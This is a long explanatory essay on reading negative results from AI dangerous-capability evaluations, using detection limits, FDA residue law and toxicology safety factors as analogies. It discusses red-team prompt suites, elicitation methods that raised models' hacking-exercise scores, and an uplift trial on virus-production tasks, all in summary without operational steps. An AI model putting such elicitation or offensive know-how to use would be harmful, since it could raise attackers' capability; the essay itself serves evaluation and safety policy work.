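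By 2026 this was a practical problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. A model that completed all five could still have a true success rate as low as 55 per cent on such tasks (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

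METR said its June figures for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust either, and it seems to have published no newer estimates by early September. More capable models have come out since, so the shortage of long tasks is probably worse now.

How much this matters depends on where the limit is. METR's tasks can easily show that Mythos Preview exceeds a limit of one hour. If a regulator set the limit at projects that take a person a month, the same tasks could support clearing a model that failed nearly everything longer than an hour, assuming a month's work is harder. But they could not show whether Mythos Preview was above or below that limit. A chemist can dilute a sample that is too concentrated for the instrument. Evaluators have to write longer tasks instead, and someone has to find out how long a skilled person takes to do them.

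### When the law forbids any trace

Legislators sometimes ban any detectable amount of a substance instead of setting a numerical limit. The Delaney clause of the Food Additives Amendment of 1958 prohibits the FDA from approving any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk.

In 1962 Congress made an exception with diethylstilbestrol (DES) in mind, a synthetic oestrogen that makes cattle gain weight on less feed. DES causes cancer, but an animal's body clears it quickly. Congress allowed such drugs if a government-approved method found no residue in the meat. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (Office of Legal Counsel, 1995) explains that meat could therefore comply even if it contained a residue too small for the approved method to find. Representative Leonor Sullivan objected that better tests too often revealed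 harmful residues after the damage was done, but the House rejected her proposal to remove the exception.

*Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974), a federal appeals court judgment published by Environmental Law Reporter, describes how better tests soon found DES residues in cattle. The FDA's approved test, which used mice, had found no DES in meat when farmers followed the rule to stop giving the drug at least 48 hours before slaughter. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture began using gas-liquid chromatography, an apparently more sensitive chemical method, and found small amounts in beef livers. A later study with radioactively labelled DES found residues 120 days after pellets of the drug were implanted in cattle. The FDA withdrew its approval of the pellets in 1973, though it said it had no reason to think they endangered public health.

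The court overturned the withdrawal, mainly because the manufacturers had no chance to answer the new evidence at a hearing. It also held that the FDA could not rely on the Delaney clause, because the agency had not yet approved the methods that found the residues. The FDA could still act under its general power to remove unsafe drugs, but it had not sufficiently investigated how the residues affected safety.

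The effective limit under a ban on detectable amounts depends on the test, not on the harm. If any laboratory's result counts, the ban gets stricter each time somebody builds a better instrument. If only an approved method counts, as the court decided, the limit stays the same until the agency approves a better method, and until then the agency may know about residues that the ban does not cover.

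The FDA later treated meat as having "no residue" if the amount was too small to pose a significant risk. The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the US government, rejected this in 1995. It concluded that the FDA could refuse to approve a drug if no test was sensitive enough, and did not have to adopt the most sensitive test available. But if a test did detect a residue of concern, the agency could not call that "no residue". In 2002 the FDA proposed to drop that definition of "no residue".

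The current rules are in *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1987, since amended). The FDA first calculates the concentration that would give test animals a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million. The manufacturer then has to supply a test that can detect the drug at or below the corresponding level, and the test must not detect any of the drug. Manufacturers no longer benefit from an insensitive test, because the FDA will not accept it.

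A law that banned AI systems with "any detectable ability" to break into computer networks would repeat the problem. Developers would prefer the weakest test that the regulator accepted, and a new prompting technique could make a system illegal even though the system hadn't changed. A regulator could instead follow the FDA by first setting the limit according to the harm, then accepting only evaluations that have detected known positives at that limit. The regulator would also need the power to reopen a clearance when somebody finds a better method, because a more effective prompt, unlike a more sensitive chemical test, can also make attackers more capable.

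## Reporting a test that found nothing

Even a test with a well-established detection limit will often find nothing, a result chemists call a non-detect. Someone then has to decide how to report it.

### What chemists write instead of zero

The laboratory in the earlier example had a method detection limit of 1.40 micrograms per litre. If a sample of well water reads 0.6, the laboratory reports "below 1.4", not "0.6" or "zero". The chemist can't tell from this reading whether the water contains arsenic, because blanks often read 0.6 and water with some arsenic in it can too.

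"Below 1.4" also shows how sensitive the test was, and it is enough to establish that the water meets a limit of 10 micrograms. A crude test kit might also find nothing, but its result would be "below 50", so the water could still be over the limit.

A reading below 1.4 doesn't show that the water contains less than 1.4 micrograms, because the laboratory would miss a sample containing exactly 1.40 micrograms half the time. For a claim about the water, the laboratory should use the higher figure of about 2.3 from the same example.

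### Deleting or replacing non-detects

A single non-detect causes little trouble, but it is hard to calculate an average or a trend from many results when some are known only to be below some number. Statisticians call such data censored.

Suppose ten wells contain 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8, 2.5, 3.0, 4.4 and 7.0 micrograms of arsenic per litre. The laboratory measures the five higher values exactly and reports the other five as "below 1.4". The average depends on how the analyst treats those five results.

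| What the analyst does with the five non-detects | Average |
|---|---|
| Uses the true values, if known | 2.20 |
| Deletes them | 3.74 |
| Replaces them with zero | 1.87 |
| Replaces them with half the limit (0.7) | 2.22 |
| Replaces them with the limit (1.4) | 2.57 |

Deleting non-detects removes only low values, so the average rises. *Rhenium in Wild Mushrooms*, a study of a rare metal, measured an exact concentration in only 20 of 121 samples. The median of those 20 was about 10.6 nanograms per gram. Keeping the other samples in the analysis as censored data lowered the median to about 1.1.

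Substituting half the limit gave almost the right answer for the wells only because the five low values happened to average 0.66. If those five wells had contained almost no arsenic, the estimate would have been about 19 per cent too high.

Environmental chemists most commonly handle non-detects by substituting a fraction of the detection limit, such as half. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, called this fabrication and warned that it can hide real differences and trends or create false ones. For example, if a laboratory buys a better instrument that lowers its detection limit from 1.4 to 0.4, an analyst who substitutes half the limit will enter 0.2 for each non-detect instead of 0.7. A chart of the results will then show the water getting cleaner even if nothing has changed.

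Some scientists are more tolerant of replacing non-detects with a fixed value. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide, recommends using the detection limit divided by √2, or about 71 per cent of the limit. *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution* points out that replacing or deleting non-detects may do negligible harm if they are few and the limit is low compared with most of the measurements.

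In *Evaluation of Statistical Treatments of Left-Censored Environmental Data*, Antweiler and Taylor (2008) checked the methods against measured values. Their laboratory at the US Geological Survey had analysed roughly 5,000 samples of water, sediment, plants and animal tissue with two instruments, one usually far more sensitive than the other. When the less sensitive instrument gave a non-detect, they could look up what the other had measured. They built 44 data sets this way and tried nine treatments on each.

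In the 32 data sets where fewer than 70 per cent of the results were non-detects, replacing each non-detect with half the detection limit gave an average within 5 per cent of the truth in 72 per cent of the sets. The best treatment overall, the Kaplan–Meier method, did so in 78 per cent. This method uses only the order of the results. If one sample is "below 1.4" and others measured 0.5 and 0.9, it divides the weight of the non-detect between those two values. It therefore needs some measurements below the higher detection limits, which Antweiler and Taylor had because their limits varied from day to day. Replacing non-detects with zero or with the full limit was among the worst treatments.

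These results are more favourable to substituting half the limit for non-detects than Helsel was. But Antweiler and Taylor added that an analyst must know exactly how the laboratory sets its limits. Some laboratories double the detection limit when they report a non-detect, so halving the reported figure only gives back the original limit. In the 12 data sets with more than 70 per cent non-detects, no method gave a good estimate of the average.

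George, Gains-Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Censoring Trace-Level Environmental Data*, also got mixed results from replacing values below a threshold with half that threshold. They took measurements of a pollutant from cooking stoves and hid the values below one of two thresholds, which censored 17 or 55 per cent of the data. Half the threshold was the least biased replacement. In simulated data with 30, 50 and 80 per cent censoring, it did worse than modern statistical methods. Every method did worse than keeping all the measurements, including those below the threshold.

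Antweiler and Taylor had found that using raw readings below the limit gave slightly worse results than replacing them with half the limit. The difference may be due to noise, because George and colleagues drew their simulated values from a known distribution, whereas a real instrument's readings near zero are unreliable and can even be negative. However, Gilliom, Hirsch and Gilroy (1984) found in *Effect of censoring trace-level water-quality data on trend-detection capability* that uncensored data worked best for detecting trends, even when the low values were highly unreliable. A laboratory can allow for both findings by publishing the raw readings and marking those below the limit.

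### From zero successes to an upper bound

When a model fails every attempt at a task, evaluators can report an upper bound on its success rate, much as a chemist reports "below 1.4". Suppose the model has a probability p of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5 per cent:

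(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model with a higher success rate would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the same formula as a special case of the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard method from 1934.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
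| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates the bound, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts.

If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts instead of never, the upper bound on its success rate rises from 3.0 to 4.7 per cent. Evaluators who dismiss that success as a fluke therefore make the same mistake as a chemist who discards a reading that doesn't fit.

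Plotting a run of failures as zero can also hide a trend. If four successive models have true success rates of 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 13.5 per cent, and evaluators give each model 20 attempts, there is about a 27 per cent chance that the first three all score zero. On a chart of the scores, the ability would then seem to appear suddenly in the fourth model. If the evaluators plotted "below 14 per cent" for the first three, readers could see that the test would probably have missed steady growth.

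A low success rate per attempt may not be reassuring, because attackers can try again. With a success rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. This matters most where attempts are easy to repeat and success is obvious, as in breaking into a computer. It matters less for a novice growing a virus, who may get few attempts and may not know which one worked.

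Regulators could allow for this by limiting the chance that an attacker ever succeeds. To show that someone with 100 independent attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even once, evaluators need 5,841 failures in a row. For the same 5 per cent limit, they need about 58 attempts for every attempt they expect an attacker to make.

### How existing evaluations measure up

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used a statistical test to assess claims that a model lacks a capability. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above the limit, as it was for the second certifier in the earlier example. They applied the test to published results and concluded that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims based on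 them.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight test suites, most of which check whether a model will give harmful answers. She calculated how often a model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully would complete each suite without giving a harmful answer. It would do so 73 per cent of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59 per cent of the time on AdvBench, which has 520. Ruling out that rate takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite had only 2,100. But seven of the eight had at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a rate of one in 100.

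Kaur's figures depend on rates she assumed, and they do not measure the quality of the prompts. But they show that the same suite can be large enough for common harms and far too small for rare ones.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi proposed saving attempts by checking the evidence after each one. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent success rate and the evaluators hope to show that the model's rate is closer to 1 per cent. A failure is 0.99/0.95 = 1.04 times as likely at a 1 per cent rate as at 5 per cent, while a success is a fifth as likely. The evaluators multiply these ratios as results come in, and clear the model if the product reaches 20. That takes 73 failures in a row, or 113 attempts if one of them succeeds.

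A model at the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluators can stop as soon as it does. With an ordinary test, stopping early because the results look good would increase the risk of a false clearance. The evaluators can also stop early if a model is clearly failing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that this approach needs up to 40 per cent fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

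A more skilful search could reduce the number of tests needed much further. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts would get a harmful result from 90 per cent of dangerous models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, someone who had thought the model equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable should now put the chance that it is dangerous at 10 per cent. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts.

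However, evaluators have to measure figures like 90 and 10 per cent, the first on known positives and the second on models they know to be acceptable. The experts' search counts as a single attempt, however many prompts they try, because they choose each prompt based on the answers to earlier ones.

### What breaks the formula

The bound holds only if the attempts are independent, and prompts written from the same template are not. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 prompts from 12 templates, 25 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. The upper bound after 300 failures is then about 3.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Kaur warns that this is only a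 rough correction and recommends a statistical model of the groups themselves.

Testing many capabilities can also raise the number of false clearances. Suppose evaluators test 20 capabilities and clear each one separately, accepting a 5 per cent chance of error each time. If the model is exactly at the limit on all 20, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false clearance is 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply, divides the 5 per cent by 20. Clearing each capability at a 1 per cent limit then takes 597 failures instead of 299.

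The correction is unnecessary if the certifier clears the model only when it passes all 20 tests. A model that is above even one limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for that limit, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of being cleared. But certifiers need to watch for repeated submissions. A developer that submits 20 slightly different versions of a model, all exactly at the limit, has a 64 per cent chance of having at least one cleared.

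The most serious problem is that test tasks may not represent real use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but may do much better on real tasks, which do not come from it. Batalis (2026) gives a biological example in *What Did We Actually Measure?* A model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols may still be unable to help work out why an experiment failed. Failing the test would not show that a model is useless in the laboratory either, because it might still be able to help with failed experiments.

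Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known suites with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows the suites do not represent ordinary use, but they were meant to represent attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

In the ICML paper *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski worked out mathematically when a limited number of tests can support a general claim. If evaluators can draw tasks at random from the setting they care about, they can estimate the model's average performance there without knowing anything about its internals.

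Testing in several settings, such as the networks of banks, hospitals and power companies, takes more attempts than testing in one. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of settings. If they overlap enough, evaluators can reweight one shared sample, and the number grows much more slowly as they add settings. For example, a task that is twice as common in banks as in the sample counts twice towards the estimate for banks.

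Claims about every possible input are much harder to support. For example, a program might accept about a million codes and do something dangerous for only 101 consecutive ones. If an evaluator doesn't know where that block is and tries 1,000 codes, the chance of hitting it is no more than about 10 per cent. The program needs only two comparisons to check whether a code is in the block, so even a very simple program can behave this way. Wu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for logic circuits and expect something similar to hold for neural networks.

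They also gave an exception for some simple families of program, in which any member that is wrong at all is wrong on half of its inputs, so a few random tests will expose it. Evaluators could use a clean test to rule out a dangerous capability on all inputs only if they had a similar reason to think that the capability, if present, would show up on many of them. Today's general-purpose models have no such guarantee, so their certificates have to be about average success on a defined set of tasks.

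### A negative result from a biology laboratory

Some evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. The trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier measured a related kind of help, and its main result was negative.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks like those involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main endpoint was completing three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing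 a virus.

Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes in total, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut novices' success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it, so the result does not show that AI does not help.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and they chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Its upper limit suggests that those models probably did not triple novices' chances on a typical task.

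The combined estimate would support clearing the models for users like these if regulators had set the limit at three times the unaided success rate, but not if they had set it at 1.5 times, even though the best estimate is slightly below 1.5.

Whether a test shows that an increase is below the limit can also depend on whether the limit is set in percentage points or as a ratio. A rough calculation from the nine successes puts the upper bound on any increase at about 5 percentage points, well within the 10-point limit used in an earlier example. But the same data can't rule out a doubling of the success rate, because when few people succeed unaided, a small increase in percentage points can be a large proportional increase. Regulators should therefore choose between points and ratios before the trial.

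Hong and colleagues also tracked participants' progress through 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though chance could explain that difference. An evaluator who recorded only the final result would have lost this information, much as a laboratory does when it discards readings below its detection limit. Evaluators therefore have reason to publish partial progress alongside the number of complete successes, especially when later models might help people complete the remaining steps.

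### Wording a negative result

Batalis, a biochemist, suggests asking what the evaluators measured in any AI evaluation and what claims those measurements support. Many reports give too little information to answer these questions. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact figures for both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of tests. None of the nine documents explained how closely related the tests were.

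Exact figures can still mislead if a report is unclear about what was counted. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, four of 328 prompts (1.2 per cent) produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Dividing four by 1,640 gives 0.24 per cent, which is wrong because the four are prompts, and some may have produced more than one bad response.

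Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for reporting a negative result. An evaluator could put the most important ones in the summary, where people who never open the full report will see them. These are the version of the model, the tools and time it had, the number of independent attempts, where the tasks came from, the upper bound and the result for a known positive. For a set of break-in tasks, the sentence might read:

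> This version of the model made 300 independent attempts, each at a different task drawn at random from the named set, with the listed tools and eight hours per task. It never succeeded, so its success rate on that set under those conditions is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The same procedure detected a known positive with a 2 per cent success rate in all 20 blind runs.

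## Extrapolating from the test to real use: safety factors in toxicology

After evaluators report a negative result, other people may use the model with better tools and more time than the test allowed. Toxicologists have a similar problem. They test a chemical on a few healthy animals, then have to set a limit for millions of people, some of them ill, pregnant or very young. They allow for the difference by dividing the tested dose by a safety factor.

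### From an animal's dose to a person's

A toxicologist gives groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical and compares each group with animals that received none. The highest dose at which she finds no evidence of harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). For example, she might give rats 1, 5 or 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for two years. If significantly more rats fall ill than in the untreated group at 25 milligrams, but not at the lower doses, the NOAEL is 5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

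She divides this by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others:

5 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day

This is the acceptable daily intake. For someone who weighs 60 kilograms, it comes to 3 milligrams a day.

If data are missing, she divides by more. Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, describe another factor of 10 for studies that lasted only a few months, which would reduce the limit to 0.005. If even the lowest dose did harm, there is no NOAEL, and she divides the lowest harmful dose by an extra factor of up to 10, depending on how severe the harm was. They suggest about 3 for fat in the liver and 10 for dying liver cells. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, which derives a limit for the industrial chemical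 HFPO-DA, also allows for gaps in the research as a whole, such as a type of study nobody has done.

Good data can remove a factor too. If people have taken the chemical for a long time in a valid study, the toxicologist doesn't need the factor for differences between species.

The method assumes there is a dose below which the chemical does no harm. Toxicologists have not generally made that assumption about chemicals that cause cancer, so they have not usually set acceptable daily intakes for them.

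### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the FDA, proposed dividing by 100. They wanted to allow for differences between animals and people, for differences among people, including those who were ill, and for the chance that chemicals in food make each other more harmful. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) says the number was set arbitrarily. An international committee on food additives also called it arbitrary when it adopted the factor in 1957.

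The explanation that the factor of 100 is 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences between people came later. By the early 1980s, regulators had stopped counting combinations of chemicals among the reasons for the factor, but they didn't reduce it. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick divided each 10 into two smaller factors, one for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react to it. For differences between species, his limited data would have supported a factor of 10 for absorption and removal alone. He chose values that multiplied to 100 so that regulators would not have to reassess every chemical.

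Dourson and Stara looked for evidence to support safety factors that were already in use. For differences between individuals, they used 490 experiments that had measured how quickly deaths among rats fell as the dose was reduced. They calculated how much a dose that killed half the rats had to be cut before it killed only about one in 1,000. A tenfold cut was enough for 92 per cent of the chemicals, and the average chemical needed only a 2.4-fold cut. But laboratory rats are much more alike than people are. From other work on children and adults, Dourson and Stara estimated that people's sensitivity might vary 18- to 30-fold.

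Their evidence on species came from chemicals that had poisoned both rats and people. People were between 2.5 and 152 times as sensitive as rats to a group of poisonous metals, and about 12 times on average. The average was 11 for single doses of six pesticides, but only about 3 for long-term doses. A factor of 10 was therefore enough for nearly every chemical among rats, but between rats and people it was close to the average for single doses, so it was too small for many of the chemicals.

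The safety factor for short studies has the best support. In 52 comparisons of short and long studies on the same chemical, the safe or harmful dose fell by less than a factor of 10 from the short study to the long one in about 96 per cent of cases, and usually by a factor of 2 or less.

### What the factor protects against

Hansson explains in *Safety Factors* that dividing a dose by 100 divides the risk by 100 only if risk is proportional to dose. With any other relationship, the risk may fall by more or less than that, and nobody knows the true relationship at very low doses.

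Since about 1990, toxicologists have tried to work out what the factor achieves by replacing each fixed 10 with a range of values and their probabilities. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, set out a general way to do this. Their method gives, with a stated level of confidence, a dose at which no more than a chosen share of people will suffer an effect of a chosen size, rather than a dose described only as safe.

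Martin and colleagues compared several such studies, in which the share of chemicals needing a factor larger than 100 ranged from under 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. They most trusted a study that implied 15 to 20 per cent for limits based on rats, but it left out especially sensitive groups. For example, chemicals that the body breaks down with one particular enzyme would need a factor of 52 to protect 99 per cent of people whose version of the enzyme works poorly. That factor covers only differences in how people process the chemical, though other enzymes may partly compensate for the poorly working one.

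The law does not define an acceptable risk for these chemicals, but Martin and colleagues say that regulators generally aim for a risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes a 2018 analysis by Chiu and colleagues of more than 600 chemicals. At 95 per cent confidence, most of the official limits they examined carried a risk between one in 1,000 and one in 100. A few carried a risk below one in 10,000, and the worst carried a risk of up to 62 per cent. These are cautious estimates, and some of the effects are mild. Still, the same routine produced limits with very different levels of protection, and a reader could not have told from the limits alone which ones were more protective.

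The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) still uses a default factor of 100 where it has no better data, although its *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* recommends that international experts evaluate the scientific basis for it. The guidance also suggests replacing default factors with ones measured for the particular chemical. A measured factor can be larger or smaller than the default.

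### Why small studies lead to higher limits

No safety factor can correct for a NOAEL that is high only because the study was poor. If a dose makes 10 per cent of animals ill, the chance that none falls ill is 35 per cent in a group of 10 (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35) and 0.5 per cent in a group of 50.

In practice toxicologists test for a significant difference from the untreated group, which makes small studies even less sensitive. If no untreated animals fall ill, a study with 10 animals in each group needs at least 4 treated animals to fall ill for the difference to be significant (by a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5 per cent level). A study with 50 in each group needs at least 5. The smaller study would therefore miss a true 10 per cent effect about 99 per cent of the time, and the larger one would miss it 43 per cent of the time.

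EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) notes that experts also use judgement, so they might be suspicious of a dose that made 3 animals out of 10 ill. But the guidance estimates that the effect at the average NOAEL is about 10 per cent for yes-or-no outcomes such as tumours. If no dose in a study has a significant effect, the NOAEL is the highest dose tested.

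COT's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), a report by the British government's advisers on toxic chemicals, points out that smaller studies tend to give higher NOAELs, which discourages larger and better ones. A company that pays to test more animals is more likely to get a stricter limit on its product.

EFSA's first limit for PFOS, a long-lasting industrial pollutant, relied on a study with few animals. *Selection of the critical effect size alters hazard characterization* (Brunken, Vieira Silva and Öberg, 2025) describes how researchers gave the chemical to monkeys for 26 weeks, with four males and four females at the lowest dose. EFSA took that dose, 0.03 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, as the NOAEL. In 2008 it set the limit 200 times lower, at 150 nanograms per kilogram a day, or 1,050 a week. The 2018 limit was 13 nanograms per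 kilogram a week, about 80 times stricter. By then EFSA had changed its method and also switched to human data, so the difference can't all be due to the small size of the monkey study.

### The benchmark dose

The statistician Kenny Crump proposed an alternative to the NOAEL in 1984. The toxicologist chooses a small effect, such as illness in an extra 10 per cent of animals, and fits a curve to the results at all the doses. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches that effect. Because the data are limited, the true value could be higher or lower, so she calculates a range for it and divides the lower end, instead of the NOAEL, by the same safety factors.

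Suppose a second laboratory repeats the rat study with 50 animals at each dose instead of 10, and the same proportions fall ill. No untreated animals fall ill in either study. The simplest suitable curve gives the chance of illness at dose d as 1 − e^(−bd), and b = 0.0197 fits the data best. The benchmark dose for a 10 per cent effect is −ln(0.9)/b, or 5.3 milligrams.

| | 10 rats per dose | 50 rats per dose |
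|---|---|---|
| Ill at 1, 5 and 25 mg/kg | 0, 1 and 4 | 0, 5 and 20 |
| NOAEL | 5 | 1 |
| Acceptable daily intake from the NOAEL | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Benchmark dose | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Lower limit of the benchmark dose (95% confidence) | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Acceptable daily intake from the lower limit | 0.028 | 0.039 |

With the NOAEL, the larger study makes the company's limit five times stricter, because 5 sick rats out of 50 is a statistically significant result and 1 out of 10 is not. The same study raises the limit by about 40 per cent with the benchmark dose, because the toxicologist can be more certain of the answer, and this gives the company a reason to pay for better evidence.

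EFSA prefers this method for all chemicals. Because nobody knows the true shape of the curve, More et al. recommend fitting 16 types of curve and averaging them, weighting each by how likely it is. They also recommend Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with what toxicologists already knew. If the upper end of the range is more than 50 times the lower end, the data may be too poor for this method.

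COT is less enthusiastic and recommends using the benchmark dose alongside the NOAEL rather than instead of it, partly because many older studies used too few doses to fit a curve. If harm appears only at the highest dose, the NOAEL may be the only option. COT's members also worried that analysts would choose studies because a curve fits them well and ignore messier ones that contain more information. Software packages can give different answers from the same data, and users may not understand how the software reached them.

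Regulators do not agree on the details either. EFSA averages the fitted curves, while the US Environmental Protection Agency usually picks the best one. When a study measures an amount, such as the level of a hormone, EFSA's default effect is a 5 per cent change, while the US agency uses a change of one standard deviation. Brunken and colleagues reanalysed four studies of PFOS and related chemicals and found that such choices substantially changed the result.

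These are good reasons to make the choices in advance and publish them, but they don't justify going back to a method that rewards small studies. COT's members defended the NOAEL by saying that toxicologists have long known it is not a dose without effects, and have allowed for this. But the usual safety factor of 100 is the same whether a study uses 10 animals or 50, so it cannot allow for the difference between them.

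### A safety factor for elicitation

For an AI system, the equivalent factor would cover the difference between the elicitation in the test and the best elicitation that anyone else achieves while the certificate is valid. Evaluators could multiply their upper bound on the model's success rate by the factor and compare the result with the limit. With a limit of 5 per cent and a factor of 3, the bound would have to be below 1.67 per cent. That would require 179 failures in a row, compared with 59 without a factor and 598 with a factor of 10. Multiplying only makes sense for low success rates, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, and it is doubtful whether capability in general can be scaled like a dose.

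The size of the safety factor should be measured, and the simplest way to measure it is to try to improve the model. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained copies to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and published the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The copies still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high capability. This resembles measuring a factor for a particular chemical instead of using the default. It works only if the researchers trained the copies about as well as a determined attacker would, even one who keeps trying for years.

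A model's performance can be improved with little computing time. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used no more than eight hours on one advanced graphics processor to raise a model's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 per cent, a factor of about 1.4. Their methods included better prompts, repeated attempts and further training on the model's own successes.

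Turtayev and colleagues reached 95 per cent on the same set of exercises in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), using ordinary prompts, tools and several attempts at each exercise. Google DeepMind's researchers had reported 29 per cent earlier that year. The two groups used different models, so elicitation explains only part of the difference. But anyone who had taken 29 per cent as the most that current AI could do would have been badly wrong within months.

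*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested how tools affect the ability of the same models to fix real software faults. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3 per cent of them when it received relevant files and had to write the repair in one go. It fixed 12.5 per cent when it could search the files, edit them and run the program, a 9.5-fold increase. With Claude 3 Opus, the same change raised the rate from 3.8 to 10.5 per cent, or 2.8-fold. GPT-4 Turbo was therefore the weaker model in the simple test but the stronger one with tools, so a certifier who used only the simple test would have underestimated both models and ranked them in the wrong order.

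Measured this way, elicitation multiplied success rates by 1.4 to nearly 10. This is far too little evidence for choosing a factor, given that Dourson and Stara had 52 comparisons for short studies alone. Researchers are also more likely to publish a technique that works, and the ratio depends heavily on how weak the baseline was. The models are now old, and developers already build many of these techniques into newer ones, so the remaining gains may be smaller. They could equally be larger, because newer models can use tools for much longer.

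### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic put a number on this kind of allowance in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing needed to train an equally good model without any improvements in technique. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities every time effective compute rose fourfold during training, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and further training. It aimed for a safety buffer of six, meaning that the tests should give a warning while a model's effective compute was at most a sixth of the dangerous level.

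The buffer had to cover growth between tests as well as any surprises. After a fourfold increase, only a factor of 1.5 remained (6 ÷ 4). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains as tools, prompting and similar techniques. Most of the techniques it reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. These estimates came from other people's results, not new experiments, and the gains applied to particular tasks. Even so, one good new technique could have used up the whole buffer between two tests.

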